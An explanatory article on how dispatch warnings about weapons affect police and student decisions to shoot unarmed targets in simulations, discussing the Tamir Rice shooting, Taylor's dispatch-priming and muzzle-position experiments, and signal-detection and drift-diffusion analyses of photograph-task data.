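# Prior threat information and the shooting of unarmed targets in simulations

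## The decision to shoot and what is known beforehand

Prior threat information is anything a person learns about how dangerous a target is before seeing the target. Patrol officers get it over the radio, soldiers get it in briefings, and weapon operators sometimes get it from a machine that has classified an object as hostile. Researchers study its effect mostly with shoot/don't-shoot tasks, simulations in which a person must fire at armed targets and hold fire at unarmed ones. They want to know whether a warning that a suspect is armed makes people more likely to shoot someone who turns out to be holding a phone or a wallet.

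### The shooting of Tamir Rice

On 22 November 2014, a man called 911 about someone in a park in Cleveland, Ohio. According to the Justice Department, which later reviewed the case for federal charges, he reported a "guy with a pistol" who was pointing it at people on the playground, and said the scene was very frightening. He also said that the person was "probably a juvenile" and that the gun was "probably fake". Mother Jones reported that he repeated before hanging up that he did not know whether the gun was real.

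The dispatcher described the suspect's clothes to the two responding officers and told them, "He keeps pulling a gun out of his pants and pointing it at people." She sent the call out as Code 1, the highest priority. She did not pass on either of the caller's doubts, so the officers believed that a grown man was waving a real gun on a playground.

The caller's doubts were lost between two people in the same large room. The call taker typed notes into the dispatch computer, and a second dispatcher, who had no other source, read them out over the radio. A county official told Mother Jones that the call taker never typed in that the gun was probably fake and the person holding it probably a juvenile. On her lawyer's advice, the call taker declined to tell investigators why. The lawyer's defence of the omission has some merit: any gun could be fake and plenty of juveniles carry real ones, so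 neither detail changes what the police have to do. But Cleveland's policy required dispatchers to relay everything in the incident record, including a description of the weapon. Seth Stoughton, a former officer who teaches law, told the magazine that officers may approach a juvenile with a probable fake very differently from an adult whose gun the witness is sure is real. Dave Warner, a consultant on emergency dispatch, agreed that the details belonged in the message, but added that nobody can know whether they would have changed the outcome.

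The officers found Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old who was five feet seven inches tall, sitting alone under a gazebo. He had a toy airsoft pistol that looked almost identical to a real .45 Colt. The patrol car slid about 40 feet on the wet ground and stopped close to him, and Officer Timothy Loehmann fired twice within two seconds of opening his door. Rice died the next day. Both officers said they had seen him reach for the gun. The surveillance video, recorded at roughly two frames a second, does not show his hands, and federal prosecutors closed the case without charges because they could not disprove the officers' account. The ABA Journal reported that the county prosecutor described a "perfect storm of errors" but saw no crime.

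The message may well be to blame, but the car's approach, the movement of the boy's arms and the look of the pistol all pushed towards the same decision, and one case cannot separate their effects. The case also differs from most of the experiments, where a good look is enough to recognise a phone. Even a careful officer with plenty of time would not have recognised this replica as fake by looking at it, so the caller's "probably fake" was more valuable than anything Loehmann could have seen from the car.

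### What a dispatch message contains

*How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) reports that dispatchers generally ask where the emergency is, what it is, when it happened and who is involved. Descriptions of the people involved cover sex, race, age, height, weight, hair colour and clothing. If the call concerns a crime, dispatchers also routinely ask about weapons, and a reported gun raises the call's priority. The dispatch message, which the emergency call centre sends to officers on their way, therefore often includes a claim about a weapon that no police officer has seen.

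That claim can mislead officers in several ways. Callers mistake harmless objects for weapons, or replicas for firearms, as happened with Rice and with John Crawford, whom police also shot while he held an airsoft gun. Some callers lie. The director of a county dispatch centre in Michigan told Johnson and colleagues that people falsely report weapons to get a faster response. A true report can also lose its qualifications when it is relayed, as happened in Cleveland. Better relaying would help preserve those qualifications but wouldn't stop callers from lying, so Johnson and colleagues suggest both that dispatchers ask callers how sure they are and pass the answer on, and that officers train in telling objects apart under pressure.

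Using the Guardian's database of US police shootings, Johnson and colleagues estimate that officers had dispatch information before shooting in 64% of cases, and information on whether the suspect was armed in 55%. These are percentages of shootings, not of calls. Warnings about weapons are therefore a normal part of the situation, though most laboratory work had left them out. The estimates do not show that warnings cause shootings, because people who really are armed are more likely both to prompt a report of a gun and to be shot. They also do not measure how often the information was false, and there is little other research on police dispatch to fill that gap.

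### Two ways to stage the decision

Experimenters have two main ways of putting this decision in front of people, and they differ in almost everything.

Life-size video simulators are training devices that many police forces already own. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) describes a typical one. A uniformed officer stands three metres from a screen two metres high, wearing a gun belt with a real Glock that the researchers have altered to fire pulses of infrared light. A researcher reads out a short prompt, for instance that the call is a domestic disturbance and there are weapons in the house. Then a filmed scene begins. The officer talks to the people on the screen and tries to control the situation until the suspect pulls out either a harmless object, such as a phone, or a handgun, which he starts firing. The equipment records where each shot lands and the time to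 the millisecond.

Simulation experiments take time. James and colleagues tested 80 officers, each of whom came in for up to four days of five and a half hours and saw six scenes a day, among other tests. Other experiments are less extensive. *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* tested the effect of the dispatch message itself on 306 officers in a simulator. *Identifying psychophysiological indices of expert vs. novice performance in deadly force judgment* (Johnson, Stone and colleagues, 2014) used 27 scenes per person but had only 24 participants.

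The alternative is a button-press task with photographs. In Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac's version, a participant sits in front of a 24-inch monitor and reads a message for two seconds, such as "The suspect is an armed Black male." One to four empty street or park scenes follow, each shown for between half a second and a second. Then a man appears somewhere in the scene holding a handgun or a harmless object, and the participant has 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The photographs show 40 men, each once with a gun and once without. Officers did 160 trials and students did 320.

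In the experiment by James and colleagues, the 80 officers faced an unarmed suspect 661 times, about eight times each, and shot him 56 times. With less than one mistake per officer, the data are enough to compare types of scene across the whole group, but far too few to describe how any one officer decides. With photographs, by contrast, each officer sees an unarmed man 80 times. The experimenter can also change the message while keeping everything else the same, whereas two filmed scenes always differ in small ways.

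Simulators are more realistic than the photograph task, as James and colleagues stress. In the photograph task, participants must press a button to hold fire, whereas an officer on the street holds fire by doing nothing. Choosing between two actions is a different mental task from choosing whether to act. A still picture also leaves out movement, speech and whether the suspect complies. Nor does the task match the legal standard, since police may not shoot people merely for having a weapon; there must be an immediate threat of death or serious injury. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the message in their study, real dispatch information arrives over several minutes, keeps changing and includes the reason for the call.

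Simulators may not show how officers would behave in a real encounter. James and colleagues point out that police departments treat the simulator as an accurate stand-in for deadly encounters, and that officers' bodies react strongly to it. However, a 2019 review article, *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training*, found no empirical validation of simulators for use-of-force training. Both can be true, because a racing pulse is a sign that an officer takes the scene seriously, but not evidence that he would make the same mistakes outside the simulator. Judith Andersen, who studies police training, suggested in an interview with Blue Line that officers may be more careful with a real person than with a video. If so, simulators overstate how often officers shoot unarmed people. It is therefore safer to use both methods to compare people who got a warning with people who did not than to rely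 on the absolute error rates.

Some newer work tries to combine realistic simulation with the kind of mathematical model that usually needs button-press data. In *Modeling police officers’ deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, 659 Milwaukee officers responded to video scenes with a realistic handgun, and the researchers fitted such a model to their responses. A sample of that size is rare. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, found only 15 studies that tracked officers' eyes during such decisions, with between 7 and 122 participants.

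### False shots, missed threats and the readiness to shoot

A person in a shoot/don't-shoot task can err by shooting an unarmed target (a false shot) or by failing to shoot an armed one (a missed threat). An experiment that counts only one of these errors can mislead badly, as a table of invented counts illustrates. Suppose that someone faces 100 armed and 100 unarmed targets under each of three conditions.

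| Condition | Armed, shot | Armed, not shot (missed threat) | Unarmed, shot (false shot) | Unarmed, not shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 |
| Warning that the target is armed | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 |
| No warning, better light | 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 |

With the warning, false shots nearly double, from 16 to 31, and missed threats fall by more than half. Better light reduces both errors. The effects differ because better light improves sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell armed from unarmed targets, whatever their readiness to shoot. The warning instead lowers the criterion, which is how much evidence of a weapon the person requires before shooting.

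Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such choices, puts numbers on this. It supposes that every glimpse of a target leaves an impression of how much the object looks like a gun. Guns leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the person shoots whenever an impression exceeds the criterion. Let H be the share of armed targets shot and F the share of unarmed targets shot, and let z turn a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

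sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Without a warning, sensitivity is 1.99 and the criterion is 0, which means no bias toward shooting or holding fire. With the warning, sensitivity is 1.97, a difference due only to rounding to whole people, and the criterion drops to −0.49. In better light, sensitivity rises to 2.95 and the criterion stays at 0. The warned person in the table therefore distinguishes armed from unarmed people as well as before but needs less evidence to fire, so he misses fewer threats and shoots more unarmed people.

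A rise in false shots can result from a lower criterion for shooting or from a poorer ability to see whether a target is armed. Researchers need to include armed targets as well as unarmed ones to tell which has happened.

The table also assumes a base rate, the share of targets that are armed, of one half. A different base rate would change the error counts even if the person responded in the same way. If only 20 of the 200 targets carried guns, the unwarned person would commit about 29 false shots and miss 3 threats. With the warned person's criterion, there would be 56 false shots and 1 missed threat. Patrol officers rarely meet anyone they would be justified in shooting, so error counts from a task in which half the targets are armed do not apply to patrol work.

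Real participants do trade one error for the other in this way. Johnson and colleagues had 102 students do the photograph task with no message and changed only the points. In one block, students gained 25 points for shooting an armed man, lost 5 for shooting an unarmed man, and lost 25 for failing to shoot an armed man. The other block reversed the incentives. When the points favoured shooting, the students shot 38.7% of unarmed targets and failed to shoot 18.8% of armed ones. When the points favoured restraint, the figures were 20.6% and 40.2%. By the formulas above, these averages give a sensitivity of about 1.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, while the criterion moves from −0.30 to +0.29, so nearly all of the change was in readiness to shoot.

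The criterion has limited explanatory power, though, because it is a single number calculated from finished decisions. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019) point out in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* that an analysis of right and wrong answers ignores how the decision unfolds in time. An officer who has heard "he has a gun" might be leaning towards shooting before the suspect comes into view, or he might start out neutral and then read a dark object in a hand as a pistol because he expects one. Either would show up as a lower criterion. To separate them, researchers need response times as well as errors, and the drift diffusion model uses both for this purpose. It treats a fast choice as a process in which noisy evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches one of two limits.

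## Officers told of a gun and shown a phone

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, collected only one decision from each officer in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, which Police Quarterly published online in December 2019. That is too few to fit a drift diffusion model, which requires many decisions from each person, but it allowed him to put 306 working officers through a life-size simulated encounter and vary a single sentence of what they heard on the way to it.

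Taylor had been a police officer and trainer. In WRTV's *Study says info police get impacts use of force*, he said he noticed during training simulations that small pieces of initial information could drastically change what officers did. According to a press article reposted by dagblog (2020), he decided to run the experiment when he learned that the dispatch information about Tamir Rice had been wrong.

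Taylor (2021), in *“Engineering Resilience” Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions*, cites an assistant sheriff of Los Angeles County who used the term "cell phone shootings" for cases in which officers shoot after perceiving a threat that does not exist. He said his department had 5 to 15 a year. The Los Angeles Police Department reported 211 shooting incidents between 2013 and 2017, and in 30 of them officers perceived a threat that did not exist. In Philadelphia, researchers counted 35 such cases among 385 shootings.

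### One call and three messages

Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. Each officer held a laser training pistol, stood alone in front of a blank screen and heard a recorded call about a "possible trespass in progress". In the call, an unfamiliar man was walking around a house in a residential neighbourhood and "peering in the windows". The dispatcher described his clothes and said he was white.

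A control group of 100 officers heard nothing else. The others received an update while supposedly on their way. Half, chosen at random, heard that the "subject appears to be holding a gun", and the other half heard that the "subject appears to be talking on a cell phone".

Then a man who fitted the description appeared on the screen, facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a phone, as if to film, or a handgun, as if to shoot, depending on the version of the video. Taylor assigned the two versions at random as well, so the message did not predict which object the man would be holding. About half of the officers who had been told of a gun saw a man with a phone, but each officer saw only one video, so none could discover how unreliable the messages were.

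The volunteers were mostly male patrol officers from 18 agencies in two states, with an average of 11 years in the job. All of those who saw the gun video shot the man, whatever they had heard beforehand. The messages made a difference when he drew a phone:

| Message | False shots | Approximate count | Odds of a false shot | Odds compared with no update (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 28% | 14 of 50 | 0.39 | 1 |
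| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 31 of 50 | 1.63 | 4.2 (1.8 to 9.7) |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 3 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.6) |

The percentages are Taylor's. The counts and everything to their right are estimates based on group sizes. The control group had 100 officers, the rest were split evenly between two updates, and about half of each group saw each video, so roughly 50 officers in each group saw the video with the phone. At that size, the percentages also correspond to whole numbers of officers.

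Odds are the number of officers who fired divided by the number who did not. After the gun message they were 31 to 19, or 1.63, and without an update 14 to 36, or 0.39. The gun message therefore multiplied the odds of a false shot by about 4.2, although the share of officers who fired only a little more than doubled. To see how far chance could have moved that ratio, one takes its natural logarithm and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

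ln(4.2) ± 1.96 × √(1/31 + 1/19 + 1/14 + 1/36) = 1.43 ± 0.84

Converted back to ordinary numbers, the range is 1.8 to 9.7. Groups of 45 or 55 officers would barely change it. The gun message raised the rate of mistaken shootings in encounters with a phone by 34 percentage points, give or take about 18. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, but the experiment does not show whether the true effect is modest or very large.

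The phone message divided the odds of shooting by about six. In odds terms, it had at least as much effect as the gun message, though the interval is wide because only three officers in the phone group fired. Press coverage focused on the 62% who fired after being told of a gun, but the 6% who fired after being told of a phone may be more useful to a dispatch centre, because it means an accurate detail about a harmless object can prevent shootings.

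### What the officers could see

Officers had little time to identify the phone, so the 62% does not necessarily show that they trusted the radio over their own eyes. The man's hands were in his pocket for the first few seconds, and the phone then appeared at the end of a fast movement that looks much like drawing a gun. In Taylor's later experiment, which used a very similar scene, officers took an average of 0.51 to 0.62 seconds to shoot the man with the gun. To get a proper look at the object, an officer would have had to wait longer than most officers waited when the threat was real.

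Taylor also counted a shot at any point in the phone video as an error, so some of the 62% may have fired at a moving hand before the phone was in view.

The message could still have been true when the officer saw a phone, since a man whom a neighbour has seen with a gun may well have pocketed it before taking out his phone. The phone contradicted only the officer's expectation that the object in the man's hand would be a gun, and the officer saw it for a fraction of a second before he had to choose. The experiment therefore tests how a warning affects the way officers interpret a glimpse, not whether a radio report of a gun would lead them to shoot a man they had clearly seen holding up a phone.

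In some real cases, the person was holding a harmless object. Taylor cites one in which officers had heard that a man was "brandishing a knife", and the first to arrive shot a man who walked up to him with a pen. In another, the call was about an elderly man "brandishing a revolver", who died when he pulled a wooden crucifix out of his pocket.

Officers can make the same mistake without any report of a weapon. In 2016 police in El Cajon, California, went to a call about a man who was "not acting like himself" and was walking in traffic. The man, Alfred Olango, kept one hand in his pocket, then suddenly drew a vaping device and extended both arms towards an officer, as if to shoot. The officer killed him. Similarly, more than a quarter of the control group shot a man with a phone after hearing only about a trespasser.

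### Confirmation bias

Taylor explains his results by confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. An officer on his way to a distant call knows almost nothing about it except what dispatch has said. Taylor argues that people facing uncertainty hold on to their first understanding even when better information arrives, and that they overrate the accuracy of what they have been told. He expects this to be worst in unfamiliar situations, and life-or-death moments are rare even for experienced officers.

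He adds that people with no time to weigh their options fall back on heuristics, quick rules drawn from experience. A hidden hand that suddenly thrusts something forward fits the pattern of an attack, and an officer who already expects a gun needs little else to take it for one.

Taylor rejects the rival explanation that officers simply protect themselves and shoot whenever there is doubt. In the university's press release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he says that officers "tended to err on the side of not making an error". The results from the group told about a phone support him, since 94% of those officers held fire when a hand came quickly out of a pocket. If officers always put their own safety first, a stranger's report of a phone should hardly have reassured them, because a wrong guess could have got them killed.

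Still, these numbers can be explained without confirmation bias, which implies that officers discount evidence against what they believe. An officer who weighed everything he saw properly would also shoot more often after a gun message, because he would start out thinking a gun more likely and would get only a glimpse before choosing. Taylor recorded whether officers fired, which fits both explanations. A longer look could help to separate them. If warned officers still shot men whose phones had been in clear view for several seconds, they would be discounting evidence. If the false shots disappeared, the message had mattered only because officers had not seen the object well enough. Whether a shift of this size was reasonable depends on how often such reports are true.

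### The reasons officers gave

After the test, Taylor talked to the officers about their decisions, as he recounts in Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. Officers often said they had fired, or held fire, because of the motion of pulling an object from a pocket. "None of them brought up the dispatch information," he said. Yet the man in the phone video made the same movement for everyone, and the share of officers who shot him ranged from 6% to 62% depending on the message. The movement may have prompted each shot, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups. Taylor concludes that the message influenced how officers interpreted the man's actions without their being aware of it.

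The conversations are much weaker evidence than the shooting rates, because an officer can know that a message affected him and still not mention it. People explaining a sudden action tend to name the last thing that happened before it. Officers also have a professional reason to mention a hand coming out of a pocket, because it looks like the immediate threat the law requires and a radio message does not. Taylor could have tested awareness more directly by asking officers before the video how likely they thought the man was to have a gun, or afterwards whether the update had influenced them.

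Later work is consistent with this pattern but does not confirm it. Tactical Science, a newsletter on police research, summarises an experiment by Cook, Summers, Paulk and Kirsch (2022) in which 39 officers from the south-eastern United States each went through twelve simulator scenarios. After each scenario, the researchers asked what had shaped the officer's decision. They analysed the answers from 233 encounters in which deadly force was necessary. Officers most often named the suspect's behaviour, such as aggression or refusal to comply, and frequently named the surroundings and the presence of a firearm. They mentioned information from dispatch or bystanders much less often. But Cook and colleagues did not give different officers different messages, so the officers may have left dispatch out because it had mattered little. Taylor's random assignment shows that a factor can double the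 rate of false shots even when officers do not mention it.

This means that an officer's sincere account of a shooting may omit one of the causes. To learn how the dispatch message contributed, an investigator has to get the recording and consider how the officer would have interpreted the same movement without the message.

### One scene, one shot

About 150 officers in the experiment faced the armed man, and all of them fired, so the results reveal very little about how the messages affected missed threats. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion cannot be used when people shoot 100% of armed targets, because no finite number of standard deviations corresponds to 100%. The results therefore cannot establish that the gun message changed only the criterion.

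It is still quite possible that the phone message changed only officers' readiness to shoot. Suppose that officers without an update would, in the long run, shoot 99.9% of men who draw a gun on them. Together with their 28% rate of false shots, this gives a sensitivity of about 3.7. If the phone message left that sensitivity unchanged and only raised the criterion until false shots fell to 6%, officers would shoot about 98.3% of armed men. They would miss roughly one threat in 60, and a group of 50 would have no misses about four times in ten. The message could therefore lead officers to miss more threats, and the increase would be easy to miss in an experiment of this size.

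Taylor did notice that officers who had heard about a phone and then faced the gun "shot much later" than the others, according to Police1, though this was an informal observation and not a measured delay. How much such a delay matters depends on how quickly the suspect shoots. Taylor scored whether officers fired, and everyone who faced the gun did. Cook and colleagues also scored who fired first, and in their experiment the suspect shot before the officer in nearly 30% of the encounters that required deadly force. If Taylor had scored this too, officers who had expected a phone might have done noticeably worse than officers who had expected a gun.

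Taylor's results also rest on one trespass call and one suspect, and *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* found that errors varied widely between scenarios and suspects. The Milwaukee officers in that experiment faced eight situations, including a traffic stop, a shoplifter in a grocery store and a domestic dispute, with 20 different actors. Statistical models that let the effects of the suspect's race, behaviour and object differ between scenarios or suspects predicted the errors far better than a model that assumed the same effects everywhere. The effect of a dispatch message might well vary too. Taylor's suspect keeps his hands hidden and then makes a very alarming movement, so an officer depends more on what he has heard than he would with a suspect who slowly holds out his wallet.

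In the article that dagblog reposted, Taylor said that the results "held for all officers no matter what", including veterans and members of SWAT teams. That may be true of his sample, but it isn't safe to treat it as a general rule. Each combination of message and object had about 50 officers, and far fewer at each level of experience, so the study could have missed even a large difference between novices and veterans.

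### Attempts to find the effect again

The closest later test that used the same combination of messages and objects had a different result. *Virtual reality for law enforcement training* (2022) describes an experiment with 77 volunteers at a conference on evidence-based policing, about half of whom worked in law enforcement. They wore virtual-reality headsets, carried a gun-shaped controller, and responded to a call about an unknown man acting strangely. The experiment randomly varied whether a volunteer got a priming message and whether the man held a gun or a phone. The message did not significantly affect their responses, but the law-enforcement officers made more accurate decisions than the other volunteers.

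This result is weak evidence against Taylor because the 77 participants were split across four conditions, with about 19 in each. If the true rates of false shots were 28% and 62%, as in his experiment, comparing two groups of that size would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be much smaller among the officers alone, with nine or ten in each condition. The result is still evidence against the idea that a message will produce a huge effect in every simulation with every kind of participant.

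In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, a master's thesis at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Forepaugh (2020) tested a small sample of undergraduates in a realistic simulator. Students who expected a threat because of the dispatch message made more accurate decisions overall and were no more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect. This is nearly the opposite of Taylor's result, since it suggests that the warning improved decisions about armed suspects without worsening those about unarmed ones. Students may treat dispatch messages differently from officers who have spent years acting on them, and the sample may have been too small to detect a rise in mistaken shootings. But an earlier experiment by Mitchell and Flin with British firearms officers found no effect from a threatening briefing, so inexperience cannot fully explain the difference from Taylor's result.

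Some evidence from real police work suggests that a dispatcher's judgement still influences officers after they arrive. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes Gillooly (2021), who found that an officer was about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental health or public assault call as high priority at the scene if dispatch had already done so. These officers had minutes to form their own view, rather than half a second. But coding a call is a much smaller decision than firing a gun, and officers who agreed with dispatch were not wrong to do so if dispatch was right.

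The evidence that the message has a large effect on false shots therefore comes from one well-designed experiment. Nobody has yet repeated it on the same scale with serving officers, though Taylor's next study repeated part of it.

### Where the gun is pointing

Taylor considers it unrealistic, and perhaps unreasonable, to expect dispatchers to keep quiet about weapons or officers to ignore what they hear. He wants officers to use tactics that give them more time to look, and his second experiment tested a very simple one. He recruited 313 officers from 23 agencies in three states and gave all of them the warning. A neighbour had reported a strange man snooping around the home of someone on holiday, and the man "appears to be holding a gun". Remsberg writes in *Study: Muzzle position can have major impact on shooting decisions* that the man appeared on a screen ten feet away with his hands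 in his jacket pockets, and six seconds later yanked out either a phone or a gun.

This time the officers already had their weapons out, and Taylor randomly assigned them one of three positions. They aimed directly at the man through the sights, or held the gun level with the breastbone, or held it at the navel. In each case the trigger finger rested along the side of the gun until the officer decided to fire. American Cop gives the results for each position:

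| Starting position | False shots when the man drew a phone | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed through the sights | 64% | 0.51 seconds |
| Level with the breastbone | 57% | 0.55 seconds |
| Level with the navel | 30% | 0.62 seconds |

All the officers who faced the gun fired, as in the first experiment, and the times are for those shots. Officers who started from the navel instead of the sights took 0.11 seconds longer to fire on average, but fired at the phone less than half as often. About 52 officers per position faced the phone, so the difference of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

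Officers who held the gun in the two higher positions also had a high error rate after a gun message, as in the first experiment, though these were different officers from more agencies. Every officer in this experiment received the warning, so it does not repeat the first experiment's comparison of warned and unwarned officers. The error rate for the lowest position was 30%, almost the same as the 28% among unwarned officers in the first experiment. Lowering the gun may therefore offset much of the harm of a false warning, though a comparison across two separate experiments can only suggest this.

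Taylor offers several reasons for the improvement. When an officer aims, his arms, hands and gun are in front of his face and may hide the suspect's hands just as the object comes out, so he has to interpret the movement of the upper body above his sights. Raising the gun from the navel also takes a moment, in which he can recognise a phone and stop. A lowered gun leaves the officer's face visible and may make it easier to calm someone down, but that cannot explain these results, because the filmed man drew at the same moment whatever the officer did.

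If the first two reasons are right, a lower muzzle, like better light, improves sensitivity rather than raising the criterion. The experiment cannot confirm this because every officer shot the armed man, whatever the muzzle position, so the formulas for sensitivity and criterion again cannot be used. Taylor also did not measure how long the officers who held fire took to decide, which might have shown whether they used the extra time.

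Taylor asks for considerably more research before anyone makes firm recommendations, and he advises departments against policies restricting where officers may point their guns. A delay of 0.11 seconds is less than half the usual interval between two shots from a semi-automatic pistol, but he did not test whether that delay makes an officer more likely to be hit. Three in ten officers still shot the man with the phone from the lowest position tested, which, according to American Cop, was higher than the one some firearms schools teach.

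## Warnings that were right three times in four

Taylor's results cannot distinguish an officer who was readier to shoot from one who mistook the phone for a gun. Johnson and colleagues tried to make that distinction with their photograph task, which records many timed decisions from each person. Their Studies 1 and 3 tested the effect of a warning. Study 2, the experiment in which students gained or lost points for shooting, served as a check on one of the measurements.

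### What the participants knew

Study 1 had 102 students and 51 officers from four police departments in the American Midwest. Before each photograph, they read a line of text that always gave the man's race and sex correctly. On half the trials, the line also described him as armed. Of the men described as armed, 75% held a gun, compared with 25% of the others. The experimenters told participants that the information about weapons would "generally (but not always) be correct" but gave no figure. After each decision, participants learned whether they had decided correctly.

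A line without the word "armed" therefore meant that the man was probably unarmed. The experiment compares people who have reason to expect a gun with people who have reason not to, so neither group is like an officer with no information about whether the man is armed. Johnson (2017), in *Dispatch Information and Police Use of Force*, the dissertation behind the article, defends this as realistic because officers encounter fewer guns on calls where nobody has reported a weapon.

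In Study 3, 118 students did 160 trials with these messages and another 160 with no text. The study also randomly assigned 100 officers from one large department to one version or the other. Each officer who got messages saw 80 men after a warning, 20 of them unarmed. About 50 officers did that version, so together they made roughly a thousand decisions after false warnings, compared with about 50 in Taylor's experiment.

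### More false shots, fewer missed threats

The table gives the average error rates that Johnson and colleagues estimated. The last two columns give sensitivity and criterion calculated from those averages, so they are approximate.

| Participants | Text before the photograph | False shots | Missed threats | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, students | Race, sex and "armed" | 29.2% | 18.9% | 1.43 | −0.17 |
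| Study 3, students | Race and sex only | 18.5% | 32.9% | 1.34 | +0.23 |
| Study 3, students | None | 20.7% | 24.0% | 1.52 | +0.06 |
| Study 3, officers | Race, sex and "armed" | 21.7% | 14.5% | 1.84 | −0.14 |
| Study 3, officers | Race and sex only | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.79 | +0.22 |
| Study 1, students and officers | Race, sex and "armed" | 20.2% | 15.9% | 1.83 | −0.08 |
| Study 1, students and officers | Race and sex only | 14.7% | 22.0% | 1.82 | +0.14 |

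In all three comparisons between the two kinds of message, the warning increased false shots and reduced missed threats. Sensitivity hardly changed, so nearly all of the effect was on the criterion.

Officers made fewer mistakes than students, but the warning multiplied the odds of a false shot by 1.8 in both groups. In Study 1, Johnson found no significant correlation between an officer's years of service and any measure of how the officer made decisions, though only 46 officers had reported their years.

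The effect is well below the factor of about four in Taylor's simulator. This may be because participants in the photograph task knew that the warnings could be wrong and saw some of them fail, while Taylor's officers had no such experience with their dispatcher. The tasks differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess. In Study 1, the warnings raised false shots by 5.5 percentage points and lowered missed threats by 6.1, a smaller effect than in Study 3. The warnings had the same wording and reliability in both studies, so the design does not account for the difference.

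The students' trials without any text, in which half of the men were armed, help to show how much of the gap came from the warning itself. Compared with those trials, the warning raised false shots by 8.5 points and lowered missed threats by 5.1, while a message without a warning lowered false shots by only 2.2 points and raised missed threats by 8.9. The comparison isn't perfect, because the trials without text also left out the man's race and sex. But it suggests that people used to getting warnings may treat the absence of one as reassurance, and be slower to recognise a gun that nobody reported.

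Because the warnings were usually true, they prevented more errors than they caused. Of every 100 men described as armed, 75 had guns. At the officers' error rates after a warning, there would be about 5 false shots and 11 missed threats. At their rates without a warning, there would be about 3 false shots and 19 missed threats. Whether the drop in missed threats justifies the extra false shots depends on how bad each error is and how often real warnings are true.

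The experimenters allowed only 650 milliseconds for a response. After a warning, officers in Study 3 took an average of 632 milliseconds to hold fire correctly. The warning made their correct shots 18 milliseconds faster and their correct decisions to hold fire 8 milliseconds slower. Researchers can use these small differences, together with the errors, to investigate at what stage the warning had its effect.

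### How the drift diffusion model works

The drift diffusion model represents a decision as a point moving between two limits. The person shoots if the point reaches the upper limit and holds fire if it reaches the lower one. Four quantities determine which limit the point reaches and when.

Before the man appears, the point rests somewhere between the limits. This starting point, β, is expressed as a fraction of the distance from the lower limit to the upper one. A value of 0.5 is neutral. At 0.6, the person needs less evidence to shoot than to hold fire.

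Once the object is visible, evidence begins to move the point. The drift rate, δ, is the average strength and direction of that movement. The drift is strongly upwards for a clear photograph of a pistol, strongly downwards for a clear photograph of a wallet, and weak for an object that is hard to make out. Because the evidence is noisy, the point moves unevenly and sometimes reaches the wrong limit.

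The distance between the limits is the threshold, α. A cautious person sets the limits far apart, which makes his decisions slower and more accurate. Someone in a hurry sets them close together, so even a brief run of misleading evidence can cause a mistake.

Finally, the model adds a non-decision time, τ, for everything other than deciding, such as taking in the picture and pressing the button, so that a slow button press isn't mistaken for a slow decision.

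In the standard version of the model, the probability of shooting is

P(shoot) = (1 − e^(−2δβα)) / (1 − e^(−2δα))

where δ is positive if the evidence favours shooting and negative if it favours holding fire.

Response times can distinguish a shifted starting point from a shifted drift rate. Suppose two people shoot unarmed men equally often. One starts close to the upper limit, where a little early noise is enough to carry him over, so his mistakes tend to be quick. The other starts in the middle but takes in evidence that points less clearly away from shooting, so his mistakes come at all speeds.

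Earlier experiments by Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson had tested whether two of the quantities behave as their names imply. The estimated threshold rose when people had longer to respond, and the drift rate fell when the experimenters blurred the guns. Nobody had yet tested the starting point in this way for this task.

### A starting point that moved the wrong way

Johnson and colleagues expected a warning to move the starting point towards shooting, since participants read it before they saw the man. They also thought it might change the drift rate, if an object seems more dangerous in the hands of someone who is supposed to be armed. The dissertation contains the average estimates for Study 1:

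| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.590 | 0.519 |
| Threshold | 1.096 | 1.014 |
| Drift rate, gun | +1.04 | +1.65 |
| Drift rate, harmless object | −2.07 | −1.51 |
| Non-decision time, gun | 394 ms | 352 ms |
| Non-decision time, harmless object | 369 ms | 367 ms |

The drift rates changed as the researchers had thought they might. After a warning, a gun produced stronger evidence for shooting, and a harmless object produced weaker evidence for holding fire. But the starting point moved away from shooting among both students and officers, and did so again in both groups in Study 3.

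The formula shows how these changes combine. With the averages for an unwarned participant and a harmless object, it gives 14.6% false shots, almost exactly the 14.7% in the data. If only the drift rate changes, from −2.07 to −1.51, false shots rise to 22.9%. Moving the starting point down to 0.519 reduces them to 17.3%, and bringing the limits closer together raises them to 19.1%, near the 20.2% that Johnson and colleagues report. The change in drift rate alone would therefore have raised false shots by more than the observed increase, but the lower starting point offset part of that rise. The averages fit less well for armed men. Without a warning, the formula gives 17.6% missed threats, compared with 22.0% in the data.

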